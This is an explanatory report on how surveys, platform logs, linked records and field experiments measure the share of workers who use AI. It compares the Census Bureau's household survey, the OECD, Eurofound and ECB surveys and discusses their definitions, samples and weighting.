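# Measuring how many workers use AI: surveys, administrative records, platform logs and field experiments

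## What a measure of AI use at work has to settle

Measures of AI use at work estimate how many workers use AI in their jobs, how much they use it, and for what. Statistical agencies, academic economists, polling firms and AI companies publish them. Interest in these measures is mostly economic. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier research on technology and wages, which found that tasks a new technology performs tend to lose value in the labor market, while tasks that complement it tend to gain value. Predicting how AI will affect pay or employment therefore requires knowing who uses it and for which work.

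Published estimates of AI use sometimes differ widely. For businesses alone, Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* lists estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent of firms. Much of that gap comes from differing definitions. The highest figure counts firms with any AI-related technology, including robots and autonomous vehicles, while a much lower one counts only firms that use AI to produce goods or services.

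To measure, for example, what share of accountants use AI and for which tasks, a researcher first has to make several decisions, and each one changes the result.

### Whom the figure describes

A measure of AI use at work has to define who counts as a worker. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, report a rate for employed adults aged 18 to 64, which leaves out an accountant still working at 67. Business surveys don't cover the self-employed, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* names household surveys as the main source on them. Some surveys count firms instead of people. A firm with 500 accountants counts as using AI even if only one of them uses a chatbot, so the share of firms that use AI doesn't show the share of workers who do.

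Researchers can't interview every worker, so they draw a sample from a source such as postal addresses, a government register of employers or the membership of an online panel. This source is called the population frame, and the results can describe only those it covers. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out people whose AI use differs from that of the people it includes. For example, people with no internet connection won't join an online panel and probably don't use a chatbot at work, so a survey of panel members will tend to overstate use.

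Nonresponse is a separate source of error, which arises when people on the frame are sampled but don't answer. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes to panels of about 200,000 firms and, by Goldschlag's account, gets answers from roughly 10 to 15 percent. That does little harm if the firms that answer resemble those that don't. If they differ, the error equals the nonrespondents' share of the sample times the gap between the two groups' rates of AI use. Suppose one in ten sampled accountants answers, 40 percent of those who answer use AI, and 30 percent of the rest do. The survey's estimate would be 40 percent when the true rate is 31 percent.

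Many surveys go to panels, which are standing groups of respondents. Researchers recruit members of a probability panel at random from a list, such as one of postal addresses. Members of an opt-in panel sign themselves up, usually online and for small payments. The Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated US survey that Bick and Blandin have run since 2020, uses an opt-in panel of about 15 million members. Bick and colleagues say that this panel is not a random sample of the population. To make up for that, they invite people in proportions that match the country on sex, age, education and several other traits, then weight the answers.

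Weighting counts some respondents more than others. If accountants make up 1 percent of the workforce but half a percent of the sample, each accountant's answer counts double. To weight for several traits at once, statisticians usually use raking. They scale the weights until the sample matches the official totals for sex, then scale them again to match the totals for age. The second step slightly upsets the match for sex, so they repeat both steps until the sample matches all the totals.

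Raking corrects a sample only for the traits used in the weighting. If people who join online panels are keener on new software than others of the same age, sex and education, a raked sample will still overstate AI use, and the error can't be detected from the survey alone. The best available check is to compare the results with an outside survey that used random sampling, as Bick and colleagues do.

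### What counts as use, and when

Anyone measuring AI use also has to define "use" and "AI". Goldschlag points out that a technical definition may confuse ordinary respondents, while a vague one can make the estimate too high or too low. Some workers also use AI without knowing it. An accountant whose bookkeeping software sorts transactions with a machine-learning model could honestly answer that she uses no AI. Her idea of what counts as AI will also shift over the years as the products she uses change.

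Narrowing the question to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request, removes some of this trouble. For their headline series, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" But the narrower question also misses some AI use at work. A bookkeeping package that uses another kind of AI no longer counts, even if the worker knows exactly how it works.

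Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about AI "in any business function". Goldschlag reports that the measured share of firms using AI jumped from 10 to 17 percent. Because the question changed, the jump is not evidence that many more firms had adopted AI.

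The reference period, the stretch of time a question covers, has a similar effect. A longer period gives a higher rate for the same behaviour because it includes more people who tried the technology and dropped it. An accountant who tried a chatbot once in March counts as a user over the past year but not over the past week. Some questions go back further than a year, as when the Census Bureau asked firms about AI use from 2020 to 2022 in the 2023 round of its Annual Business Survey. "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" states no period, so respondents have to choose their own.

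### Which accountants

A job is the work one person does. An occupation is a group of jobs with similar tasks, and statisticians need a code for each occupation before they can describe a group such as accountants.

US agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, its 2018 version has 23 major groups (22 civilian and one military), 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code that shows which groups it belongs to. In 13-2011, the code for accountants and auditors, the 13 stands for business and financial operations, the 2 for a minor group within it, the 01 for a broad occupation and the final 1 for the detailed one. Because accountants and auditors share this code, the SOC can't separate them even at its finest level. O*NET, the Labor Department's database of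 occupations, lists job titles for the code that range from Certified Public Accountant to Revenue Tax Specialist. A finance director who trained as an accountant gets a different code, because the SOC puts people who mainly plan and direct under management.

Surveys often can't use even this much detail. In a household survey, coders typically work from a job title and a very brief description of duties, and they can't call the respondent back with questions. The Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey that is the main US source on employment, uses about 500 detailed occupations. It has no questions about AI, though its sample is large enough to make it well suited to counting AI users. Analysts with few respondents use the major occupational groups instead, which put accountants in the same category as human resources specialists and market research analysts. The rate of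 AI use for that category may be quite wrong for accountants.

Outside the United States, the common reference is the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). The International Labour Organization's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007) set out the current version, ISCO-08. The organization is a United Nations agency. ISCO-08 has ten major groups and adds a digit at each level: 2 for professionals, 24 for business and administration professionals, 241 for finance professionals, 2411 for accountants. It groups jobs by the level and specialization of skill they require, whereas the SOC groups them mainly by the work performed. The codes don't match one for one, so comparisons between American and European surveys are safer at the broad levels.

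Occupation codes also change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the current review of the SOC to finish by the beginning of 2027, and any new version to take effect in 2028. Adoption rates by occupation from before 2028 may not be comparable with later ones.

### Which tasks

Two people with the occupation code 13-2011, which covers accountants and auditors, can spend their weeks very differently, one auditing payrolls and the other filing tax returns. Researchers therefore want to look at the tasks within an occupation, and nearly all of them use O*NET to do so.

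The most detailed level of O*NET consists of task statements, each written for one occupation. *Future of Work with AI Agents (2025)* counts 18,796 of them across 923 occupations. Accountants and auditors have 29, including "Prepare adjusting journal entries" and "Prepare detailed reports on audit findings". This occupation-specific wording makes the statements poorly suited to comparing an accountant with a lawyer.

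The levels above use wording that occupations can share. Bick and colleagues count 2,040 detailed work activities, which combine into 332 intermediate activities, then 37 work activities, then 9 broad ones. (The detailed count depends on the release; O*NET's reference file for release 30.3, *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs*, has 2,087.) For example, an accountant's detailed activity "Prepare financial documents" belongs to the intermediate activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets", which belongs to the work activity "Documenting/Recording Information". The nine broad headings, such as "Identifying and Evaluating Job-Relevant Information", are vaguer still.

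From the detailed activities upward, every item in O*NET's hierarchy belongs to exactly one item on the level above. Task statements sit below the detailed activities, and O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* links each detailed activity to several task statements and each of those statements to one or more detailed activities. Researchers who move from task statements to activities therefore have to choose how to split or average, and they can choose differently.

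Choosing how finely to describe work involves a trade-off. A broad work activity such as "Getting Information" applies to accountants and most other office workers, so learning that AI helps with it tells us almost nothing about accounting. Task statements are more specific, but the list is too long for survey respondents to complete. Classifying AI use by task is also difficult because, as Bick and colleagues observe, an O*NET task combines a basic activity with the occupational purpose it serves. Someone who uses AI to reword a paragraph could be working on an audit report or a legal brief, and the paragraph's text may not be enough to tell which.

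### Capability, exposure, adoption and intensity

People slide between these four words constantly, and a good deal of confusion about AI at work comes from it.

Marta is a hypothetical auditor at a regional accounting firm. An AI model can check her client's ledger against its bank statements. This capability is a fact about the technology and the task, so it doesn't depend on whether Marta has ever used a chatbot. An exposure score predicts how far AI could help with or perform an occupation's tasks. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes scores that researchers have built from expert ratings, patent texts and AI test results. Each score belongs to an occupation, so Marta has the same score as every other accountant and auditor in the country.

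Now suppose Marta's firm forbids staff to paste client records into outside software, so she checks the ledger herself. Last Tuesday, though, she spent ten minutes having a chatbot tidy the wording of an audit report. She is an adopter if the survey question is about last week. At the task level, she has adopted AI for writing reports but not for checking ledgers. Her intensity of use is ten minutes in a 40-hour week, or about 0.4 percent of her time. Economists call whether she uses AI the extensive margin and how much she uses it the intensive margin. An adoption rate counts Marta the same as a colleague who works with AI all day.

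Adoption rates for tasks also need a carefully chosen denominator. Suppose Marta's office has ten accountants, six of them prepare tax returns, and three of those six use AI to do it. The adoption rate for the task is three out of six, or 50 percent, because the other four accountants don't prepare returns. The three are also 30 percent of all the accountants, which is a correct answer to a different question. Now suppose the office sends 100 messages to a chatbot in a week and 80 are about tax returns. That 80 percent is a share of messages. One person could have sent all 80, and you can't tell from the messages how many colleagues sent none.

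### The kinds of evidence

Yin and Ogut judge that no single source covers capability, adoption and intensity on a large scale. National surveys of workers include both users and non-users, but each round usually has too few respondents for reliable rates by detailed occupation. The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey is the official American example. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has developed surveys of workers in manufacturing and finance to compare countries.

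Platform logs are records of conversations with an AI product, classified by topic or task. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by O*NET work activity, far more material than any survey yields. But logs include only people who use the product. Reweighting can make accountants' share of the conversations match their share of the workforce, but it can't add the missing non-users.

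Linked administrative data join survey answers to government or employer records about the same people. Bick and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of German workers that Lindenlaub and colleagues linked to such records. In a field experiment, researchers give an AI tool to some workers and withhold it from others. The results are strong evidence of how the tool affects their work, but weak evidence of how many workers would have started using it on their own.

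| Kind of evidence | Whom it covers | Non-users included? | Occupation detail | Task detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official household survey | People across one country, from a government frame | Yes | Mostly major groups | Low: room for a few questions |
| Cross-national survey | Workers in several countries, sometimes in chosen industries only | Yes | Broad groups | Low |
| Researcher survey | Often panel members, weighted to national totals | Yes | Detailed codes possible, with few respondents in each | Medium: ten listed activities per worker in the Real-Time Population Survey |
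| Platform log | Users of one product | No | Usually a guess from the content of the chats | High |
| Linked records | Survey respondents with matching records | Yes | Detailed codes possible, limited by the number of respondents | Only what the survey covered |
| Field experiment | Workers at the firms or in the groups under study | Yes, as a comparison group | One or a few occupations | High, for the chosen tasks |

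## The US Census Bureau's household survey

The Census Bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey (HTOPS) goes to a random sample of US addresses. In March 2026, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks. Nine months earlier, 57 percent of adults had said that someone in their household used AI. These figures are not evidence that AI use stalled, because the bureau asked different questions and collected the data in different ways.

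### From pandemic survey to panel and back

The bureau launched the survey in April 2020 as the Household Pulse Survey, to find out quickly how the pandemic was affecting households. It moved the questions to a standing panel of households in October 2024, according to its *OMB Information Collection Request Supporting Statement A*, a filing with the White House budget office, which must approve federal surveys. The bureau relaunched the survey under its present name in January 2025. In March 2026 it replaced the panel with a new sample for each round, both for speed and because panel members drop out over time, which can leave the rest less representative.

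Both designs draw their samples from the Master Address File, the bureau's list of homes in the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The Census Bureau's *Source of the Data and Accuracy of the Household Pulse Survey (HPS)*, which covers the February 2025 round, puts the list at about 147.7 million homes. The list includes the homes of people who would never sign up for an online panel, which is the survey's main advantage over opt-in panels. For the panel, the bureau's statisticians sorted addresses by the likely race and Hispanic origin of their residents and sampled most minority groups more heavily, so that estimates for those groups would be reliable.

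The bureau recruited the panel in three rounds. In the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024 it wrote to about 105,000 addresses, enclosing $5 and promising $20 for a first questionnaire, and 17,917 households joined. In February 2025 it invited about 110,000 more, and 11,296 joined. The total of 29,213 households was well short of the goal of 36,748.

The bureau took ten months to publish the survey's first answers about AI, which it collected in June 2025 and released on April 23, 2026. When a member of the public commenting on the 2026 plans raised concerns about how often the bureau was releasing data, the bureau replied that the new design would streamline its processing. The new design seems to have helped. The bureau published tables for March 2026 on July 23, after it had released the file of individual responses.

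### How many households answered

The Census Bureau invited about 30,000 households to take the June 2025 survey. In *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), the bureau wrote of "a sample of about 30,000 households", and in a newsletter it wrote that it had "surveyed about 30,000 households". A reader could reasonably take either phrase to mean that 30,000 households replied. In the 2025 version of its *OMB Information Collection Request Supporting Statement B*, the bureau gave the sample as 29,213 panel households and predicted that about 55 percent of them, or 16,000, would respond.

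Even 16,000 may be too high. In February 2025, 6,740 of the 17,917 panel households answered, a rate of 37.6 percent. At that rate, the June survey would have received about 11,000 replies.

The same caution applies to the March 2026 survey. The Census Bureau's *New Data Tables Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026) gives its sample as about 136,000 households. In the 2026 version of its supporting statement, the bureau planned to write to 135,645 addresses and expected 10 percent to respond, or about 13,564 replies. The sample was more than four times as large as in June, but the bureau expected fewer replies. Panel members had received $5 for each questionnaire, whereas in March the bureau paid nothing and sent up to three letters.

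The 55 percent response rate is not directly comparable with the 10 percent rate because it leaves out everyone who ignored the invitation to join the panel. The bureau had invited about 215,000 addresses in all, so 16,000 replies would be only about 7 percent of them. The Census Bureau makes the same correction for February 2025 and gets an overall response rate of 6.4 percent.

Because so few households reply, the survey's estimates depend heavily on weighting. For the February 2025 round, statisticians first gave each sampled household a weight equal to the number of homes in its region divided by the number sampled there. They redistributed the weight of households that didn't answer to similar ones that did, then scaled the weights to match the number of occupied homes. Next, they multiplied each household's weight by the number of adults in the home to get a weight for people. Finally,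 they adjusted these weights to match population totals for education and for race and Hispanic origin, each broken down by age and sex, using a method called raking.

The bureau also published how far the sample was from the population before and after raking. It measured this with a coverage ratio, which is the population implied by the weighted sample divided by the true population. A ratio of 1 is a perfect match.

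| Group, February 2025 | Before raking | After raking |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–24 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Ages 30–34 | 0.73 | 1.39 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| No high-school diploma | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| High-school diploma | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 1.59 | 1.00 |

Before raking, the sample had far too many graduates and almost no one under 25. Raking corrected the share of graduates but not the share of young people, because there were too few young respondents to weight up. Statisticians had to merge groups with fewer than 30 respondents, and the raking never matched all the totals at once. After weighting, the share of people aged 18 to 24 in the sample was still only about two-fifths of their share of the population.

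These ratios are for a round with fewer respondents than either AI survey, so they may overstate the problem in the later data. They still show which workers could skew the results. Graduates report more AI use than other workers, so without weighting, a sample with the wrong share of graduates would badly distort the AI figures. But raking corrects only for the traits it uses, which didn't include occupation, so the weighted sample could still contain too many office workers within each age and education group.

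People with no internet access are a particular concern in a survey about AI. Panel members could answer by telephone, but the bureau's documents are inconsistent about whether people could do so in March 2026. In Supporting Statement A, the bureau plans to collect data "entirely on the web", while in Supporting Statement B it lets people without internet access answer by calling in. Either way, probably few people used the telephone, and those who did are unlikely to be heavy users of chatbots.

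The Census Bureau labels the whole survey experimental, which means that the data may not meet some of the bureau's statistical quality standards (Census Bureau, *Household Pulse Survey*).

### Two different questions about AI

In June 2025, the bureau listed eight uses of AI and asked whether anyone in the household had used AI for each one in the last two months, according to 33n's *Inside Atlanta's AI Habits*. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57 percent of adults said yes to at least one, while 33n gives 56.1 percent of households. The gap may come from weighting, since the bureau supplies separate weights for adults and households, and a home with four adults counts for more under the adult weights.

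In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked workers whether they had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, the bureau's article reporting the result, gives no reference period for this question. The period must be longer than a week, because 30 percent of the workers who reported using AI also said they hadn't used it in the last week.

| | June 2025 | March 2026 |
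|---|---|---|
| Whose use counts | Anyone in the household | The worker who answers |
| Where | Anywhere | At work |
| Period | Last two months | Longer than a week |
| Listed uses | Eight | 11 job tasks |
| Any listed use | 57% of adults | 55% of workers |
| Households invited | 29,213 panel members | About 135,645 addresses |
| Replies expected | About 16,000 | About 13,564 |

A household question is a poor measure of whether any one person uses AI at work. An accountant who never uses AI but whose teenage son uses it for homework would correctly have answered yes in June 2025. That month, adults aged 40 to 54 unexpectedly reported more household use (65.2 percent) than those aged 25 to 39 (62.6 percent), perhaps partly because more of them live with teenagers or students.

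The June figure closest to AI use at work is 20.9 percent, much lower than 57 percent. According to USAFacts, it is the share of adults who said that someone in their household had used AI as an assistant for work projects. The most common use was searching for information, at 35.1 percent, followed by brainstorming or generating ideas, at 22.9 percent. Some people probably did these two things for their jobs, so 20.9 percent may be too low for use at work. It also covers all adults, including retired people, so the difference between it and the March figure does not measure growth.

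### What workers reported in March 2026

The five most common tasks, each as a share of all workers, were:

- searching for information or technical help (37 percent)
- writing communications, documentation or instructions (32 percent)
- generating ideas (32 percent)
- interpreting, translating or summarizing information (31 percent)
- administrative tasks (27 percent)

Smaller shares reported coding or modeling, customer support, or managing logistics and supply chains.

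These five percentages add up to 159, but only 55 percent of workers used AI for anything on the list, so the average user chose almost three of the top five tasks. People may use AI in several ways, but the items also overlap. An auditor who pastes her notes into a chatbot and asks for a draft memo has arguably summarized information, written a communication and done an administrative task in one request.

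The bureau then asked the 55 percent of workers who had used AI how often they had used it at work in the last week. Among them, 24 percent had used it every day, 46 percent on at least one day but not every day, and 30 percent not at all. As shares of all workers, about 13 percent used AI every day that week and another 25 percent used it on some days, for a total of roughly 38 percent. One could correctly report an adoption rate of 55, 38 or 13 percent from this survey, depending on how recently and how often someone must have used AI to count.

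The bureau put the question about time saved to an even narrower group, workers who had used AI in the last week. It asked them how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without AI.

| Time saved | Share of last week's users | Approximate share of all workers |
|---|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% | 6% |
| Three to four hours | 15% | 6% |
| One to two hours | 31% | 12% |
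| Less than an hour | 25% | 10% |
| None | 10% | 4% |
| AI required extra time | 3% | 1% |

Workers can only guess how much time AI saved them, because they have to imagine doing the same week's work without it. They may also forget the time they spent correcting the AI's mistakes. Their answers can't give a reliable average either, because the top category has no upper limit. The average saving would be a little under two hours if people in that category saved five hours each, but more than two and a half if they saved ten.

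Differences between groups also depend on whether the base is all workers or only AI users. Among all workers, 46 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or higher had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 25 percent of those with some college or an associate's degree and 16 percent of those with a high-school diploma or less. The gap is much smaller among AI users, where 75 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or higher had used AI on at least one day in the last week, compared with 62 and 59 percent in the other two groups.

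Men and women differ in how intensively they use AI. Among users, 30 percent of men and 17 percent of women had used it every day in the last week, but similar shares hadn't used it at all that week (29 percent of men and 32 percent of women). A survey that asked only whether people had used AI in the last week would have missed most of the difference. Men and women also differ in the tasks they use AI for. Of all male workers, 42 percent had used it to search for information, compared with 31 percent of female workers. Men and women also work in different occupations, and the published figures don't show how much of these gaps is due to occupation.

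AI use differed only modestly by age. Of workers aged 18 to 49, 34 percent had used AI for writing, compared with 29 percent of those aged 50 and over. The bureau found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in using AI to search for information. It tests such comparisons at the 90 percent confidence level, so when no real difference exists, a gap will still appear significant about one time in ten. Because few people under 25 had answered in February 2025, the figures for ages 18 to 49 may not describe the youngest workers well.

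### What the bureau counts as AI

Workers who took the March survey saw AI defined as the capability of computers to perform tasks typically associated with human intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and perception. The examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition.

The definition covers far more than chatbots. Phones have had voice recognition for over a decade, so a nurse who dictates her notes could truthfully report using AI to write documentation. It is even harder to decide what counts as using machine learning. Search engines use it to rank results, and translation tools and email filters also depend on it. A worker who took the definition literally could count every online search as using AI to search for information. This literal reading is easiest for "Search for information or technical help", which is also the most common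 task on the list.

A questionnaire can show which technologies people use by listing them separately. *Proposed Supplement Questions*, a draft set of AI questions for businesses, lists 18 technologies, with separate boxes for machine learning, speech or voice recognition, and large language models (the systems behind chatbots). The March survey does not separate them, so a worker who dictates notes gives the same answer as one who has a chatbot write them.

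The broad definition seems more likely to raise the 55 percent figure than to lower it, but the size of the effect is unclear. Many people skip definitions, and by 2026 most of them probably thought of chatbots when they saw the word "AI". Someone who has used speech-to-text for years may not think of it as AI. On the other hand, none of the four examples mentions generative AI, so a few people may have left out the tools that most researchers want to count. The 55 percent figure is not an estimate of how many workers use generative AI, and anyone comparing it with a figure from Gallup or another pollster needs to check how that poll defined AI.

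### What a list of 11 tasks can show

The fixed list has the advantage of showing every worker the same items. If 46 percent of graduates and 16 percent of workers with no more than high school say they use AI to summarize information, the gap can't come from the two groups having seen different lists. Repeating the list in a later survey could show whether each use is growing. Concrete tasks also help people remember using AI. Someone who would answer no to "Do you use AI at work?" may remember, when she reaches the translation item, that she used AI to translate a supplier's email last month.

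That makes the share reporting any use depend on the list of tasks, and adding a twelfth could raise it but not lower it. The Census Bureau notes that earlier research found people say yes more often when they have to answer yes or no to each item than when they tick all that apply. In June 2025 the bureau tested the two formats itself, though with questions about government programs. A change in the number of tasks or the answer format could therefore move the 55 percent even if nobody changed how they work.

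The larger weakness is that the listed tasks have to make sense to workers in every occupation. "Administrative tasks" could mean scheduling for a receptionist and reconciling accounts for a bookkeeper. An auditor who uses AI to look for suspicious payments has no obvious box to tick, and if she picks "search for information", her answer leaves out the most distinctive part of her use. The Real-Time Population Survey addresses this by showing workers activities chosen for their own occupations.

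The percentages are shares of all workers, not just those who do the task, so they are not adoption rates for the tasks. Few workers manage supply chains, so few will report using AI to manage them, even if nearly every supply-chain manager does.

### Which workers the data can separate

The bureau releases the individual responses in a public-use file, so researchers can make estimates that aren't in the published tables. The Census Bureau's *Household Pulse Survey Public Use File (PUF)* explains that each release comes with a data dictionary and with replicate weights, which are alternative versions of the survey weights, for calculating margins of error. The file includes education, age and sex, so a researcher could estimate, for example, the AI use of women over 50 without a degree. The bureau chose the March sample size to support estimates for the four Census regions and the ten largest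 metropolitan areas.

The bureau's announcements of the June and March data listed employment status and "sector" among the topics, but neither occupation nor industry. Sector probably refers to the type of employer, such as government or a private company. That would separate an auditor at a state agency from one at an accounting firm, but it wouldn't separate either of them from a receptionist in the same office. On this evidence, the survey can't be used to estimate what share of accountants use AI, or even what share of people in business and financial occupations do.

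Adding an occupation question would make it possible to estimate AI use for the 22 major occupation groups, but the sample would be too small for most individual occupations. If six in ten of the 13,564 expected respondents had jobs, the sample would contain about 8,100 workers, an average of 16 for each of the roughly 500 occupations in the Current Population Survey. Because each round uses an independent sample, researchers could pool several rounds to make the group estimates more precise, provided the bureau asked the same AI questions each time. The Census Bureau's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2026) scheduled three more rounds, for July, September and October 2026.

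The American Time Use Survey, another federal survey, may be a better place to ask about AI. Its respondents report how they spent a single day. The Federal Register's *Proposed Information Collection; ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026), published in July, describes a plan to add questions on AI to the survey. Respondents come from households that have already taken part in the Current Population Survey, where interviewers record each worker's occupation.

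## The OECD's surveys and other cross-national instruments

To learn whether workers in the United States use AI more than workers elsewhere, researchers have to ask workers in several countries the same questions. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has done this twice, and several European institutions run their own surveys. Their estimates of the share of European workers who use AI range from 12 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026, and growth in AI use explains only part of that difference.

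### The OECD's surveys of employers and workers

The OECD AI Surveys of Employers and Workers use two questionnaires. According to the OECD, the employer survey covers how and why firms adopt AI, and the worker survey covers what using it is like. The first round, in early 2022, included over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 2026 round included over 22,000 workers and over 8,000 employers in more countries and industries.

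The OECD's publications give different counts of the countries that took part in 2026. The abstract of *The employment impact of AI*, an OECD policy brief from December 2026, gives 14. The OECD's overview of the surveys lists 13: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* ("AI rarely leads to layoffs"), a 2026 report on the results in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, also gives 13. Thirteen is the safer figure because the 14 comes without a list. Belgium and Poland ran only the worker survey, so the employer results cover 11 countries.

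An average across these 13 countries can't stand in for the OECD as a whole, because they are not a random selection of its members. In September 2025 slides announcing the second round, the OECD wrote "New participants always welcome!", which suggests that governments chose whether to join. Canada and France took part in 2022 but are not on the 2026 list.

The OECD calls the 2026 data "timely, comparable and representative", but its overview doesn't explain how the OECD selected workers in either round, what quotas it set, how it defined AI or how finely it coded occupations. "Representative" could mean that the OECD drew workers at random from a register, or that volunteers from an online panel matched the workforce on age and sex. The second would be a much weaker guarantee for a survey about software.

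The worker results reported from the December brief are about jobs and don't include an adoption rate. Kommersant reports that 8 percent of workers knew of AI-related job cuts at their employer, and that 16 percent seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year. Neither figure can substitute for the share who use AI. Workers who have never used a chatbot can still fear losing their jobs to AI. The 8 percent figure also depends heavily on large employers, where thousands of people may know about the same round of cuts.

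### What the first round left out

The 2022 survey covered only manufacturing and finance, which excluded most kinds of work, including nursing, teaching and retail. It also covered some occupations only in part. An accountant at a bank or a car manufacturer could take part, but one at an accounting firm could not, because statisticians class accounting firms as professional services. So even with perfect sampling, the survey couldn't have produced a rate of AI use for accountants as a whole.

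An average across finance and manufacturing can also misstate AI use in the two industries combined, and it doesn't cover other workplaces such as hospitals. In the European Central Bank's 2024 consumer survey, workers in financial services reported more AI use than those in any other sector. Suppose 40 percent of finance workers and 20 percent of manufacturing workers use AI, and manufacturing employs three times as many people as finance. A sample with equal numbers from each industry would give a rate of 30 percent, but the correct rate for the two together is 25 percent.

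The OECD states the restriction in the abstract of its main report on the round, *The impact of AI on the workplace*, but later summaries omit it. The OECD's *Using AI in the workplace*, for example, reports that "four in five workers say that AI improved their performance at work". The Asia Business Daily's *OECD AI Report* specifies that these were workers who used AI in finance and manufacturing, a far narrower group. People who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, so surveying only current users usually makes the tool look better than it is. The workers were also describing the AI of early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

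The 2026 round covered more industries, which fixed the problem of a narrow survey population but made change harder to measure. To compare the rounds fairly, a researcher would have to include only manufacturing and finance workers in the five countries that took part both times (Austria, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States). The OECD also updated the questionnaires, so only unchanged questions could be compared.

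### Employed people who use AI

The OECD also publishes data on how people use information and communication technology (ICT). It reports that in 2025, 41.1 percent of people in employment used generative AI tools, as did 36.7 percent of unemployed people, three-quarters of students, and 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people. The OECD grouped people by whether they had a job, regardless of what they used AI for, so the 41.1 percent can include people who used it only outside work, such as an accountant who used a chatbot only to plan a holiday.

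In its household survey, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, first asks people aged 16 to 74 whether they have used any generative AI tool in the last three months. Those who say yes then tick whether they used it for private purposes, work or formal education, and can tick more than one (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Gap*).

The OECD's 41.1 percent covers use of generative AI for any purpose, so it is an upper limit on the share of the same respondents who would have reported using it for work. The true share for work is probably well below that. In Bick and colleagues' own surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries, an average of 51 percent used generative AI outside their jobs and 34 percent used it for their jobs.

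### Face-to-face interviews in 35 countries

The European Working Conditions Survey has the strongest sample of the instruments in this section. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, ran it in 2024 in the 27 EU countries, Norway, Switzerland and several countries that hope to join the EU. Interviewers questioned a random sample of working-age people in person, for 45 minutes on average. About 36,600 of them were employed or self-employed.

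Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, found that 12 percent of these workers used generative AI for their jobs. The rate ranged from under 3 percent in the lowest country to about a quarter in the highest. The main drawback is that Eurofound did most of the interviews in the first half of 2024, so the 12 percent figure is a good baseline but a poor guide to current use.

### The European Central Bank's consumer survey

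The European Central Bank (ECB) runs a much more frequent survey, mainly to learn what households expect to happen to prices and incomes. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* reports that it covers about 20,000 people a month in 11 euro area countries. In May 2024 the ECB asked workers whether they personally used AI in their jobs, giving ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. About a quarter said yes, according to *AI adoption and employment prospects* (Dias da Silva and Weißler, 2025).

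The share then doubled, from 26 percent of respondents in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. These figures come from *AI adoption and the productivity promise* (Sondermann, Dias da Silva and Lebastard, 2026), published on the ECB's blog in August, as quoted in Human Progress' *AI use reaches a majority of workers in Europe*.

*AI, jobs and prices*, by Meyer (2026) with Dimitris Georgarakos and Geoff Kenny, is another ECB analysis, published on November 27. It found that 44 percent of employed respondents used AI at work at least weekly in August 2026 and about 18 percent used it daily, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The 44 percent is consistent with the 52 percent, because someone who uses AI twice a month counts only toward the higher figure.

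The ECB survey and Eurofound's European Working Conditions Survey are harder to reconcile. In the first half of 2024, the ECB survey found that 26 percent of workers used AI, while Eurofound's found 12 percent. Country coverage can't fully explain the gap, although the ECB covered 11 euro area countries and Eurofound covered 35, some of them much poorer. Even the highest national rate in Eurofound's survey was only about 25 percent, so no selection of its countries could average 26 percent.

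Two other differences probably matter more. The ECB asked about artificial intelligence in general, while Henseke's figure is for generative AI only. The ECB also collects its answers online, and Dias da Silva and Weißler warn that this may make their share of AI users higher than in surveys not conducted online.

A later result from the ECB survey also suggests that its respondents use AI more than the people around them. According to iefimerida's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek news report on the November analysis, respondents expected 46 percent of workers in their sector to be using AI in five years, less than the 52 percent of respondents who already reported using it. This is weak evidence, because people are bad at guessing what others do at work, but it fits with the survey having attracted too many AI users.

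Differences between groups are easier to trust than the overall level, since a bias that affects everyone about equally largely cancels out. In the 2026 results, 61 percent of highly educated respondents used AI, compared with 37 percent of those with less education. Users averaged between 2.5 and 2.9 days a week in every demographic group. Education seems to affect whether euro area workers use AI much more than how often they use it.

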